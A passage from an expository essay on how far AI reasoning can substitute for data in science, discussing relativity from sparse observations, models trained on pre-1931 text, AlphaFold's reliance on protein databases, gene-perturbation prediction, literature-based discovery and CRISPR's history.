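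titotal's main objection is that a webcam does not record the effects that matter. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but the attraction is tiny. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and a special balance in a draught-proof case.

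The webcam would show two apples falling side by side at the same rate, without moving towards each other. To explain that with Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to imagine an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It could just as well suppose that the ground exerts a constant pull on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so it would be a mistake to deduce relativity from them.

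The numbers support titotal. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction due to the strength of gravity is about

*GM* / (*Rc*²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where *M* and *R* are now the Earth's mass and radius. After falling one metre the apple is moving at 4.4 metres per second, so the correction due to its speed is about

*v*² / *c*² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

Over a one-metre fall, the larger correction is less than a millionth of a millimetre. A one-millimetre pixel is about 1.4 million times too coarse to show it. Averaging measurements reduces the error only by the square root of their number, so shrinking a one-pixel error to the size of the correction would take about two trillion independent measurements. At 30 frames per second, that is over 2,000 years of video. Even then, the correction would look almost exactly like a slightly different strength of gravity. The superintelligence has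 no other way of knowing that strength, so a longer video of the same kind would not help it tell the two apart.

The best reply in the comments on titotal's essay points out that if Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same frames, the frames are no evidence for Newton's either. Newton's theory may seem like the default only because people find flat space familiar. A mind that knew the geometry of curved spaces equally well might find Einstein's equation just as simple. The commenter added that relativity would seem more natural still to a superintelligence that had already thought of quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, because in that framework a force carried by a particular kind of particle has to behave at low energies as general relativity predicts. titotal answered that relativity may well be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein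 knew about light and electricity, but that three frames would not supply this knowledge.

Other commenters argued that the picture holds useful information apart from the fall. Shadows and the bending of light in water drops on the apple might reveal the laws of light, which might then lead to relativity. However, titotal pointed out that a webcam reduces the spectrum of light to three numbers per pixel. Commenters also argued that Newtonian mechanics alone could not produce the chemistry that apples and camera-makers depend on, so their existence is evidence for deeper laws. But that evidence points to quantum mechanics before relativity, and somebody could have simulated the apple.

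The argument from simplicity seems right, but it makes the apple almost irrelevant. The superintelligence would get relativity from mathematics and a preference for simple laws, and the three frames would merely be consistent with it. Yudkowsky's claim may therefore be literally true, since he claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering relativity. titotal's accelerating spaceship is close to the idea that started Einstein on his theory, so a superintelligence that considered that possibility might well pursue it. But it could not learn from the apple whether relativity was true, and would need observations of something like Mercury's orbit or an eclipse.

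### Models that have never read about relativity

A fairer test would give an AI roughly what Einstein had. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently. Such a model would still have a head start on Einstein in 1907, since by 1911 he had published both special relativity and the equivalence principle, which relates acceleration to gravity.

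Existing AI systems cannot take the test because their training data includes many accounts of relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling them to forget it does not work reliably. Researchers therefore have to train a new model from scratch on old text.

For a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He prompted it with the physics that led to relativity and quantum theory, and reported partial successes along with doubts about how much they meant. One reason for doubt, which applies to any test of this kind, is that a prompt describing the right experiment has already picked out the important facts, which Einstein had to do for himself. *GPT-1905*, a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens published before 1905, learned about Max Planck's early work on radiation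 but not about special relativity.

Levine and colleagues trained a much larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cut-off is too late to test whether the model could arrive at relativity, but the team can test whether it anticipates later inventions. In one experiment, they showed it a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years after the cut-off, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

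Later knowledge also leaked into the training text. Old books can have modern introductions, and modern documents can have the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In a test, a model could appear to discover relativity when it was actually recalling a single leaked page on the subject.

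*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring how surprising a dated description of each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 is to each model. Surprise should be higher for events after the cut-off, and for these models it is. This is reassuring about events in general, but a few leaked pages of physics could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of events.

The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Text quality matters too. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on pages scanned by standard software performed only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Learning more from each token would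 help further, because the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed.

### Learning orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoided leaks by using only simulated orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

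They then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it further on a sample of the true gravitational forces, asked it to predict others, and used software to find a simple formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and all of them were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses led to Newton's law every time.

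The result shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee an understanding of the cause, but the simulated data made the cause hard to find. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so each simulated planet moved in a perfect ellipse. Johannes Kepler had described such ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model can predict them without using the concept of force. Real planets disturb each other's orbits, which is how Le Verrier found Neptune. Those disturbances show why a general law is useful, and the simulated data lacked them. In a second experiment, the team used pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a wrong formula, but two such bodies also follow ellipses.

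*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the model failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added small random errors during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. Given 100 past positions, the model learned Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers could read an orbit's size and shape from its internal activity with an *R*² of about 0.998.

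When the researchers let the model see only the last two positions, it learned something close to Newton's force instead, with an *R*² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough because, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine where it goes next. But the researchers chose this restriction because they already knew Newton's law. They also knew to look for the force inside the model, which did not write out an equation. The version that learned ellipses predicted the orbits more accurately over long periods, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. Newton's law is more useful for extrapolating to new situations, such as a spacecraft firing its engines, where an ellipse fitted to its past path would no longer predict its motion.

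Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcome", and asked for the other 440 values. Most of the answers were poor. All three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, but they failed to recognise that it applied here. AI has improved so much since then that this result is only weak evidence about current systems.

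A small model's failure to discover relativity is weak evidence about large models, because a model with 3 billion parameters may be too weak to follow a long physical argument. A clear success would be more informative, because it would show that the old evidence was sufficient for a fairly modest reasoner. The strongest models might be capable of the discovery, but their training data already contains the answer. A better test for them is to propose a new theory that later observations confirm.

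### Whether AI can invent a theory

Zahavy doubts that current language models could do this. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three types. Deduction works out what follows from known rules, and induction finds a rule in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, as Le Verrier did when he explained the path of Uranus by an unseen planet. Zahavy thinks that AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, and that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive his equations. But Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of the abduction needed to reach those assumptions. Einstein reached them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and language models have no physical experience to draw on. Zahavy suggests that AI systems may need interactive simulations of the physical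 world where they can try such thought experiments.

Zahavy argues against the view, championed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that scientific discovery is a form of data compression. On that view, a good theory is a short program that reproduces the observations, much as in Solomonoff induction. Zahavy replies that Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the observations, so Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. A system seeking better compression would probably have added Vulcan to Newton's theory, because curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it.

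This is a good objection to a method that improves a theory by small steps, each of which must reduce the error. It is a weaker objection to using compression to judge finished theories. Solomonoff induction considers every program at once, so it can reach a simple theory without passing through complicated ones. Einstein also had more to learn from than Zahavy suggests. Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicted special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could plausibly find contradictions of this kind in the scientific literature. Einstein's imagined fall supplied no new data. People had written about falling, lifts and weight for centuries, and a model may not need a body to combine what they wrote.

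Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, are more hopeful about what AI could eventually do, although they agree that something is missing. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI producing the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put a question mark in place of an example of the third. They also say that AI in physics has been moving away from theory. Early programs searched for explicit equations, while recent successes such as weather models predict well without producing equations. They attribute this shift largely to researchers choosing to build systems that predict accurately, because such predictions are immediately useful. They want systems that can ask good questions and pursue a risky idea long enough to test it.

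Their question mark therefore partly reflects what people have asked AI to do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that AI can help produce very long and original arguments, though in a field that needs no measurements. The proof makes it seem less likely that AI is permanently unable to invent physical theories, but it doesn't show that AI would know which theory to believe.

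### When several theories fit

Particle physics already has more theories than its data can separate, as Amodei noted, and its history shows how far reasoning can be trusted in that situation. In 1930 physicists could not account for some of the energy in a type of radioactive decay. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the exact conservation of energy, while Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now known as the neutrino, carried the energy away. By the method of Jimenez and colleagues, Pauli's idea was about 20 times as plausible as Bohr's, because Bohr's broke three established rules. Pauli was right, but nobody detected a neutrino directly until 1956.

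In the 1950s the same respect for established rules misled physicists. They assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish between left and right, because every test involving electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force had supported this. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the existing evidence and pointed out that nobody had tested the rule for the weak nuclear force. Their reanalysis revealed the gap, but it took an experiment to settle the question. Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators ran one with radioactive cobalt and found in 1957 that the rule failed completely. Jimenez and colleagues estimate that the theory that broke the rules has prevailed in 20 to 40 per cent of comparable disputes in modern physics.

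Several current disputes are harder because the rules do not favour either side. Experiments have measured the differences between the squared masses of the three types of neutrino, but have not firmly established whether the third type is the heaviest or the lightest. Jimenez and colleagues note that the apparent strength of the evidence depends on the prior analysts choose. The three best-known versions of the seesaw mechanism, one of several proposed explanations of why neutrinos have mass, break none of the established rules. Neither do several theories that would unite the forces of nature. Some of those theories predict that protons very occasionally decay, which physicists can test only by watching enormous numbers of protons for years.

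## Protein structure: prediction built on measured structures

AI's best-known success in science, predicting protein structures, depended on a huge collection of observations, whereas Einstein worked from a handful. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds and whose order is called the protein's sequence. The chain, usually several hundred amino acids long, folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Measuring this shape is expensive, while the sequence can be read cheaply from DNA.

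To measure a protein's structure, a laboratory has to produce the protein in quantity and purify it. It then usually crystallises the protein and scatters X-rays off the crystal, or freezes the protein and images it with an electron microscope. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) put the cost of a single structure at $100,000 to $300,000 and the time at months to years. Many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme that ended in 2017, obtained structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected.

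The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, collects measured protein structures. In 2021 it held just over 180,000 structures of some 55,000 distinct proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (2021), while biologists had recorded almost 220 million protein sequences. At $100,000 each, 180,000 structures would cost $18 billion.

In principle, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could do without most of this archive, because proteins fold according to known laws of physics. But a chain of only 100 amino acids can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, and no existing formula reliably distinguishes the right shape from others that look almost as plausible. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold avoided the full calculation by learning from measured examples, so in that sense data replaced intelligence, as well as the reverse.

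### From related sequences to a shape

AlphaFold starts by searching databases for sequences related to that of the protein it is predicting. Humans, yeast and bacteria have many proteins that descend from a common ancestor, and these usually keep the same shape even as their amino acid sequences change.

Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. A mutation that reversed one charge would make them repel each other, which might ruin the protein unless a second mutation reversed the other charge. The two positions therefore tend to change together in the sequences that survive, even though they are far apart along the chain.

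This signal is easy to see with 200 related sequences. If each position is positive half the time and the two vary independently, about 100 sequences will have opposite charges. If 180 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. With only ten sequences, nine or more will have opposite charges by chance about 1 per cent of the time. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, so if they all varied in this way, about 480 pairs would give a false signal.

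Even a real correlation between two amino acids does not prove that they touch. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C may change together without touching. Closely related species also share amino acids simply through inheritance. AlphaFold learned to interpret these patterns, partly by filling in amino acids that its developers had hidden, rather than applying a fixed statistical formula.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network turns the patterns into a shape. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. Some updates involve three positions at a time, because the distances between them must be possible in space. For example, if A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, A and C cannot be more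 than 11 units apart.

A final stage treats the amino acids as separate pieces, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates each one into place. The network then feeds the result back through itself to refine it. During training, the developers compared the predicted atom positions with measured ones and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

The system's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 helped little. Jumper and colleagues also removed two large databases that include sequences from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. They scored the results from 0 to 100 on a scale called GDT, which measures how much of the predicted structure is close to the measured one. Removing either database alone lowered the average score by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins'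 scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

### The 2020 result and what followed

The standard test of such methods is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Competitors receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. In CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

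AlphaFold did more than copy the archive. Its median error was only 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative among its training structures.

In 2022, CASP15 showed a similar jump for complexes of several proteins. For CASP16, in 2024, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reported that the competitors got the overall fold of every target right, and called the prediction of such folds "nearly solved". Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, wrote that the assessments used to test whether the methods were useful at all, and now mostly measure how close they are to making experiments unnecessary. But the organisers, CASP (2026), also thought the 2024 results suggested a plateau.

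The first reports from CASP17, in late November 2026, suggest that combining methods still helps. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report, 毛 and 杨 (2026) describe a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin that came first in several protein categories. Its system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best result. The rankings do not measure how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

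### Learning from its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold on structures that nobody had measured. They trained a first network and used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 proteins from their sequences. They then kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three quarters predictions and one quarter measured structures. They report that this method, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably, although a network trained only on measured structures was already very accurate.

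The second network could learn from the first one's predictions because it had to reach the same answers from less evidence. The first used all the related sequences it could find, but the second saw only some of them and often only part of the protein. The 355,993 sequences were also real observations, and they contained information about shape that the measured structures alone did not. As with language models, keeping real data in the training mixture guards against model collapse.

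### General-purpose AI with and without the databases

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) separated reasoning from data more directly. It tested 12 coding agents, which are general-purpose AI systems that write and run their own programs, on proteins from CASP16. The agents could not use AlphaFold or any other specialised neural network. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the GDT scale when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not.

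Even with the databases, the agents depended on finding a similar structure. They scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor to the original system, on proteins with a close match, but averaged less than half its score when a search found none. Physics did not make up for the lack of a match. Standard formulas for judging a shape's physical plausibility were barely better than guessing at picking the better of an agent's two attempts at a structure.

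An agent may also remember a great deal about proteins from its training, so the score of 24.1 does not measure reasoning alone. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that recall explains much of such systems' apparent skill. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, offers evidence from 668 little-studied bacterial and archaeal proteins. Given the start of a protein, Fable 5.2 guessed the next amino acid correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when Tu shuffled the sequence. It also did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if it had learned from sequence databases.

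OpenAI's models showed no sign of this training in Tu's test, yet they can do useful work on proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that they designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. This is some evidence that reasoning and general knowledge can achieve a lot. But design is easier than prediction in one respect, because a designer can choose a simple, stable shape instead of having to predict whatever shape evolution produced. OpenAI also needed laboratory tests to find out whether the designs worked.

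### RNA, with far fewer measured structures

RNA allows a rough comparison of similar methods with different amounts of data. Like a protein, RNA is a chain that folds. It is made from four kinds of unit, and cells use it to carry genetic messages and to do some of the same jobs as proteins. Only about 1% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank are of RNA alone.

In CASP15, deep-learning methods did worse than human experts at predicting RNA structures, according to *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*. Researchers then enlarged their training data through faster experiments, cheap low-resolution measurements and self-distillation, and AlphaFold 3 extended the AlphaFold approach to RNA. However, the CASP organisers concluded from CASP16 and a later public contest that deep learning was usually no better than older methods. They also concluded that both "fail badly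 in the absence of homologous structural information", that is, without measured structures of related molecules.

*Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* (2026) reports that predictions of local helices were reliable, but predictions of how several RNA molecules fit together were speculative. Helices form largely by simple rules about which units pair, so researchers can infer them from theory and related sequences. Those rules are much less useful for predicting how the helices pack together, and measured examples would help most there.

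The shortage of structures is probably only part of the explanation. RNA molecules are often more flexible than proteins. Each position in an RNA sequence can also carry at most 2 bits of information, compared with about 4.3 for a protein, because RNA has four kinds of unit instead of twenty. The CASP organisers say that new methods are appearing quickly, so the gap may narrow.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

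Cell biology is one field where data is plentiful but mostly of the wrong kind. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and switching one off changes how active many of the others are. Biologists would like to predict these changes, partly to find targets for drugs. They could test every gene separately, but there are about 200 million pairs of genes.

Developers have trained large "foundation models" on gene activity in tens of millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting gene activity after a change to one or two genes. None of the seven beat the simple methods. *Simple controls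 exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models.

*Systema* (2025) found that two simple baselines did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. One predicts the result for an untested gene by averaging the results of all the other experiments. The other predicts the result for a pair of genes by averaging the two single-gene results. For example, if a third gene's activity is 80 after switching off the first gene and 60 after switching off the second, the prediction for switching off both is 70. Cells react to many different disturbances in similar ways, so the average across experiments is often a good guess even though it contains no information about the untested gene.

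Earlier comparisons used baselines that were easier to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), which introduced one of the three models, compared it with an older deep-learning model, a method based on an estimated network of genes, and the assumption that a perturbation changes nothing.

A model can learn less from these datasets than one might expect from the number of cells. The GEARS model was trained on two datasets, each with measurements from more than 170,000 cells, but the datasets covered only 1,092 and 1,543 genetic changes. Cells with the same gene switched off largely repeat the same experiment, so the effective sample size for predicting the effect of changing a new gene is closer to a thousand than to 170,000.

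Foundation models learn from many more cells, but mostly from cells in which nobody had changed a gene. If two genes tend to be active together, one may control the other, or a third may control both. The example of the blood protein and the disease had the same identification problem, and data from more undisturbed cells would not necessarily solve it. AlphaFold had better evidence of cause and effect because protein sequences record which mutations survived natural selection, so the databases hold the results of an enormous number of natural experiments.

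The argument about gene prediction continues. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, notes that several newer comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It advises choosing the measure according to the intended use, which seems sensible because a drug developer may care about a few genes rather than the average error over thousands. Newer models can also predict more, such as the one in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025), which predicts the effects of chemicals as well as genetic changes.

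But simple methods remain hard to beat. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) considers a related task, predicting how a group of cells will respond to a treatment tested only on other groups. A method with no neural network equalled or beat the deep-learning models on all four datasets.

### Whether AlphaFold replaced experiments

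For a biologist who needs the approximate shape of an ordinary protein, intelligence, in the form of AlphaFold, has replaced experiments. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a graphics chip, plus the time to search the databases, instead of months in a laboratory. By 2022 DeepMind's public database held over 200 million predicted structures, more than 1,000 for every measured one, and in 2026 an atlas made with another tool, ESMFold2, extended the collection much further (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

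The evidence favours the other reading, that AlphaFold drew out information already contained in old experiments. Predictions get worse when related sequences are scarce, RNA methods fail without similar measured structures, and even the best general-purpose agent scores less than half as well without the databases.

AlphaFold's advantage over its rivals in 2020 came mainly from a better method, including its built-in knowledge of geometry. The rivals had access to the same public archive, and several used the same very large sequence database, but the best of them had a median error almost three times as large. Nobody has measured how many more structures the older methods would have needed to match AlphaFold's accuracy, so we don't know how much data the better method could replace.

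Laboratories also kept measuring structures. Mohnen and Gans studied about 530,000 proteins, comparing those with confident AlphaFold predictions to those without, before and after AlphaFold's release. For proteins whose whole structure was predicted with confidence, the rate of new measured structures rose by 41 per cent, and the rate of follow-up structures, for proteins already in the archive, rose by 64 per cent. Proteins with confident predictions also tend to be better studied, which could bias the comparison, though Mohnen and Gans allowed for different trends among proteins that differed in such ways before the release.

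A predicted shape can make an experiment easier. X-ray measurements, for example, lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and researchers can often supply it by starting from a similar shape, such as a predicted one. Much of the new experimental work recorded proteins in different shapes or attached to other molecules, details that a single predicted structure does not provide.

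### Structures that still need measuring

Antibodies are a major weakness of current methods, according to the CASP organisers. The part of an antibody that binds to a virus changes within one person's lifetime, so there is no long record of the two evolving together. A newly invented drug molecule also has no evolutionary history with the protein it binds to, and predictions are least reliable when the archive contains few similar examples. Many proteins from viruses and parasites have too few known relatives, and very large assemblies are also difficult to predict.

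Some proteins change shape as they work. AlphaFold is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which may not be the one a protein takes when a drug binds to it or when conditions in the cell change. Researchers can use AlphaFold's confidence estimates to decide where a measurement is most needed. On 10,795 recent protein chains, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

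However, laboratories have not moved towards the least-known proteins. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in the number of proteins measured for the first time, and those proteins tended to be more similar to ones already in the archive. Structures with new folds became less common. A laboratory that measures an unusual protein bears the full cost, while much of the benefit may go to whoever trains the next prediction system.

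## Discoveries found in existing databases and literature

AlphaFold learned from archives that biologists had filled for other purposes. Those archives, and the millions of papers in medical journals, may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. If they contain many, a capable reasoner could make a lot of progress before needing new measurements.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic demonstration in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries in the fingers and toes tighten, so the skin turns white and then blue. Swanson ran no experiments. He put together 25 articles about what fish oil does to the blood and 34 about Raynaud's, and drew a conclusion that nobody had published:

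- Eating fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) less sticky, and helps blood vessels to relax.
- People with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that narrow too readily.
- Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

No citations between the two groups of articles revealed the argument. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for them is now a field called literature-based discovery. Usually, one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C.

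DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah soon ran a clinical test, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cooling took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 minutes to 47. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, not in the secondary form, which accompanies other diseases. Swanson wrote in a letter to the journal that had published part of his argument that the trial supported his main point, that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge.

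The evidence that fish oil helps Raynaud's is fairly weak. Among the patients with primary Raynaud's whose attacks the researchers could trigger at the start, five of 11 taking fish oil later stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine taking olive oil. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.05, but an exact calculation shows that chance would favour fish oil by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* describes the evidence for such supplements as preliminary. Swanson's reasoning produced a sensible idea, but larger trials are needed to find out how well it works.

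Language models can now look for such connections on a much larger scale. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that Robin, its system of AI agents, had proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris, which they do poorly in this disease. Researchers tested some of the drugs it suggested on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results and then suggested ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. In the laboratory, ripasudil made the cells take up considerably more debris.

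FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But Robin chose it after receiving the results of the first experiment, so reading alone did not produce the final hypothesis. The experiments also used debris in a dish as a proxy for eyesight, and only a trial in patients could show that ripasudil prevents blindness.

Testing is expensive because there are so many possible connections. Suppose that 2,500 of the 25 million possible pairings of 5,000 drugs with 5,000 diseases are effective treatments nobody knows about. A system that recognises 80 per cent of the good pairs and wrongly proposes 1 per cent of the others would list 2,000 real treatments among about 252,000 proposals, so fewer than one in a hundred would work. If a better reasoner made only a tenth as many false proposals, about 7 per cent would work. Intelligence would replace experiments here, since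 each success would need roughly a ninth as many tests, but most of the proposals would still be wrong.

### What held up CRISPR

The history of gene editing gives mixed support to Amodei's claim that a shortage of intelligence slows progress. He cites the long delay before gene editing as evidence, but only some of the steps toward it came from comparing DNA sequences, and others came from experiments.

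| Year | What researchers learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *E. coli* has a strange series of repeated DNA sequences | Sequencing a nearby gene |
| 2005 | The DNA between the repeats often matches viruses, which suggests an immune system | Comparing sequences |
| 2006 | The system may use RNA copies of that DNA to recognise a virus and disable its RNA | Comparing sequences |
| 2007 | Bacteria that gain DNA matching a virus become resistant to it | Experiments |
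| 2008 | RNA does guide the system, but the usual target is the virus's DNA | Experiments |
| 2011 | One version of the system needs a second RNA that nobody had noticed | Sequencing RNA from cells |
| 2012 | A purified protein, Cas9, cuts whatever DNA its guide RNA matches | Experiments |
| 2013 | Cas9 can edit genes in human cells | Experiments |

The comparisons revealed what the system was for, and much of how it worked, before anybody had tested it. The main error was the guess about RNA, which was reasonable because plants and animals have a defence that works that way.

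Nobody could have made the crucial comparison in 1987, however, because the databases held few virus genomes and no complete bacterial genome. Other researchers sequenced these over the next two decades for their own reasons. A better reasoner might have saved a few years. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, had noticed the matches by 2003, but several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005.

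Biologists had seen a possible use for CRISPR by 2008, when Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system targets DNA and pointed out that being able to direct it at a chosen sequence could be very useful. The tool took another four years because researchers still had to find out which protein does the cutting and which RNAs it needs.

### Searching the sequence archives

Biologists routinely deposit DNA and RNA sequences in public archives, often after examining only the part that interested them. A sample of soil or seawater contains genetic material from thousands of organisms, so researchers may never closely examine most of each record.

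The Serratus project, published in 2022, looked for new viruses in archived sequence data from 5.7 million samples, about 10 million billion letters in total. Nearly all viruses that store their genes as RNA need a particular enzyme to copy it, so the researchers searched for anything resembling the gene for that enzyme. They found well over 100,000 new RNA viruses, when biologists had previously known of about 15,000. But a sequence from a mixed sample does not always show which organism the virus infects, and it seldom shows whether the virus causes disease.

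Comparing sequences with each other is harder than looking for one known gene. A billion proteins form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to check. In 2023 Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, and his collaborators avoided this with an algorithm called FLSHclust. It gives each protein a set of short labels, calculated so that similar proteins are likely to share one, and then compares only proteins with a label in common. The work grows roughly as

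*N* log *N*

instead of *N*², where *N* is the number of proteins. For a billion proteins that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, some 17 million times fewer.

A single computer search found 188 previously unreported groups of genes linked to CRISPR. Researchers then needed separate laboratory experiments to work out how each of four systems behaves. One of the four cuts RNA and appeared to be a new, seventh type of CRISPR.

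Some searches strongly suggest what a protein does because they start from a part whose function is known. In 2025, Faure, Saito and colleagues reported one such search in *TIGR-Tas*. They started with the part of Cas9 that holds the guide RNA and looked for proteins with a similar sequence or structure, including similarities that structure prediction can reveal when sequences have drifted apart. They then searched again from what they found. This led them to a family of proteins, found in viruses and parasitic bacteria, that also use RNA to find DNA. According to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*, researchers can reprogram these proteins to target any DNA sequence, and the proteins are much smaller than CRISPR systems, which should make them easier to deliver into cells.

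### The Claude search

All these methods search only for features that their designers chose in advance, so they miss oddities the designers did not anticipate, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. A human expert reading the sequences might notice such oddities, but nobody can read billions of them. Yoon's team, at Anthropic, tested whether language models could do this reading.

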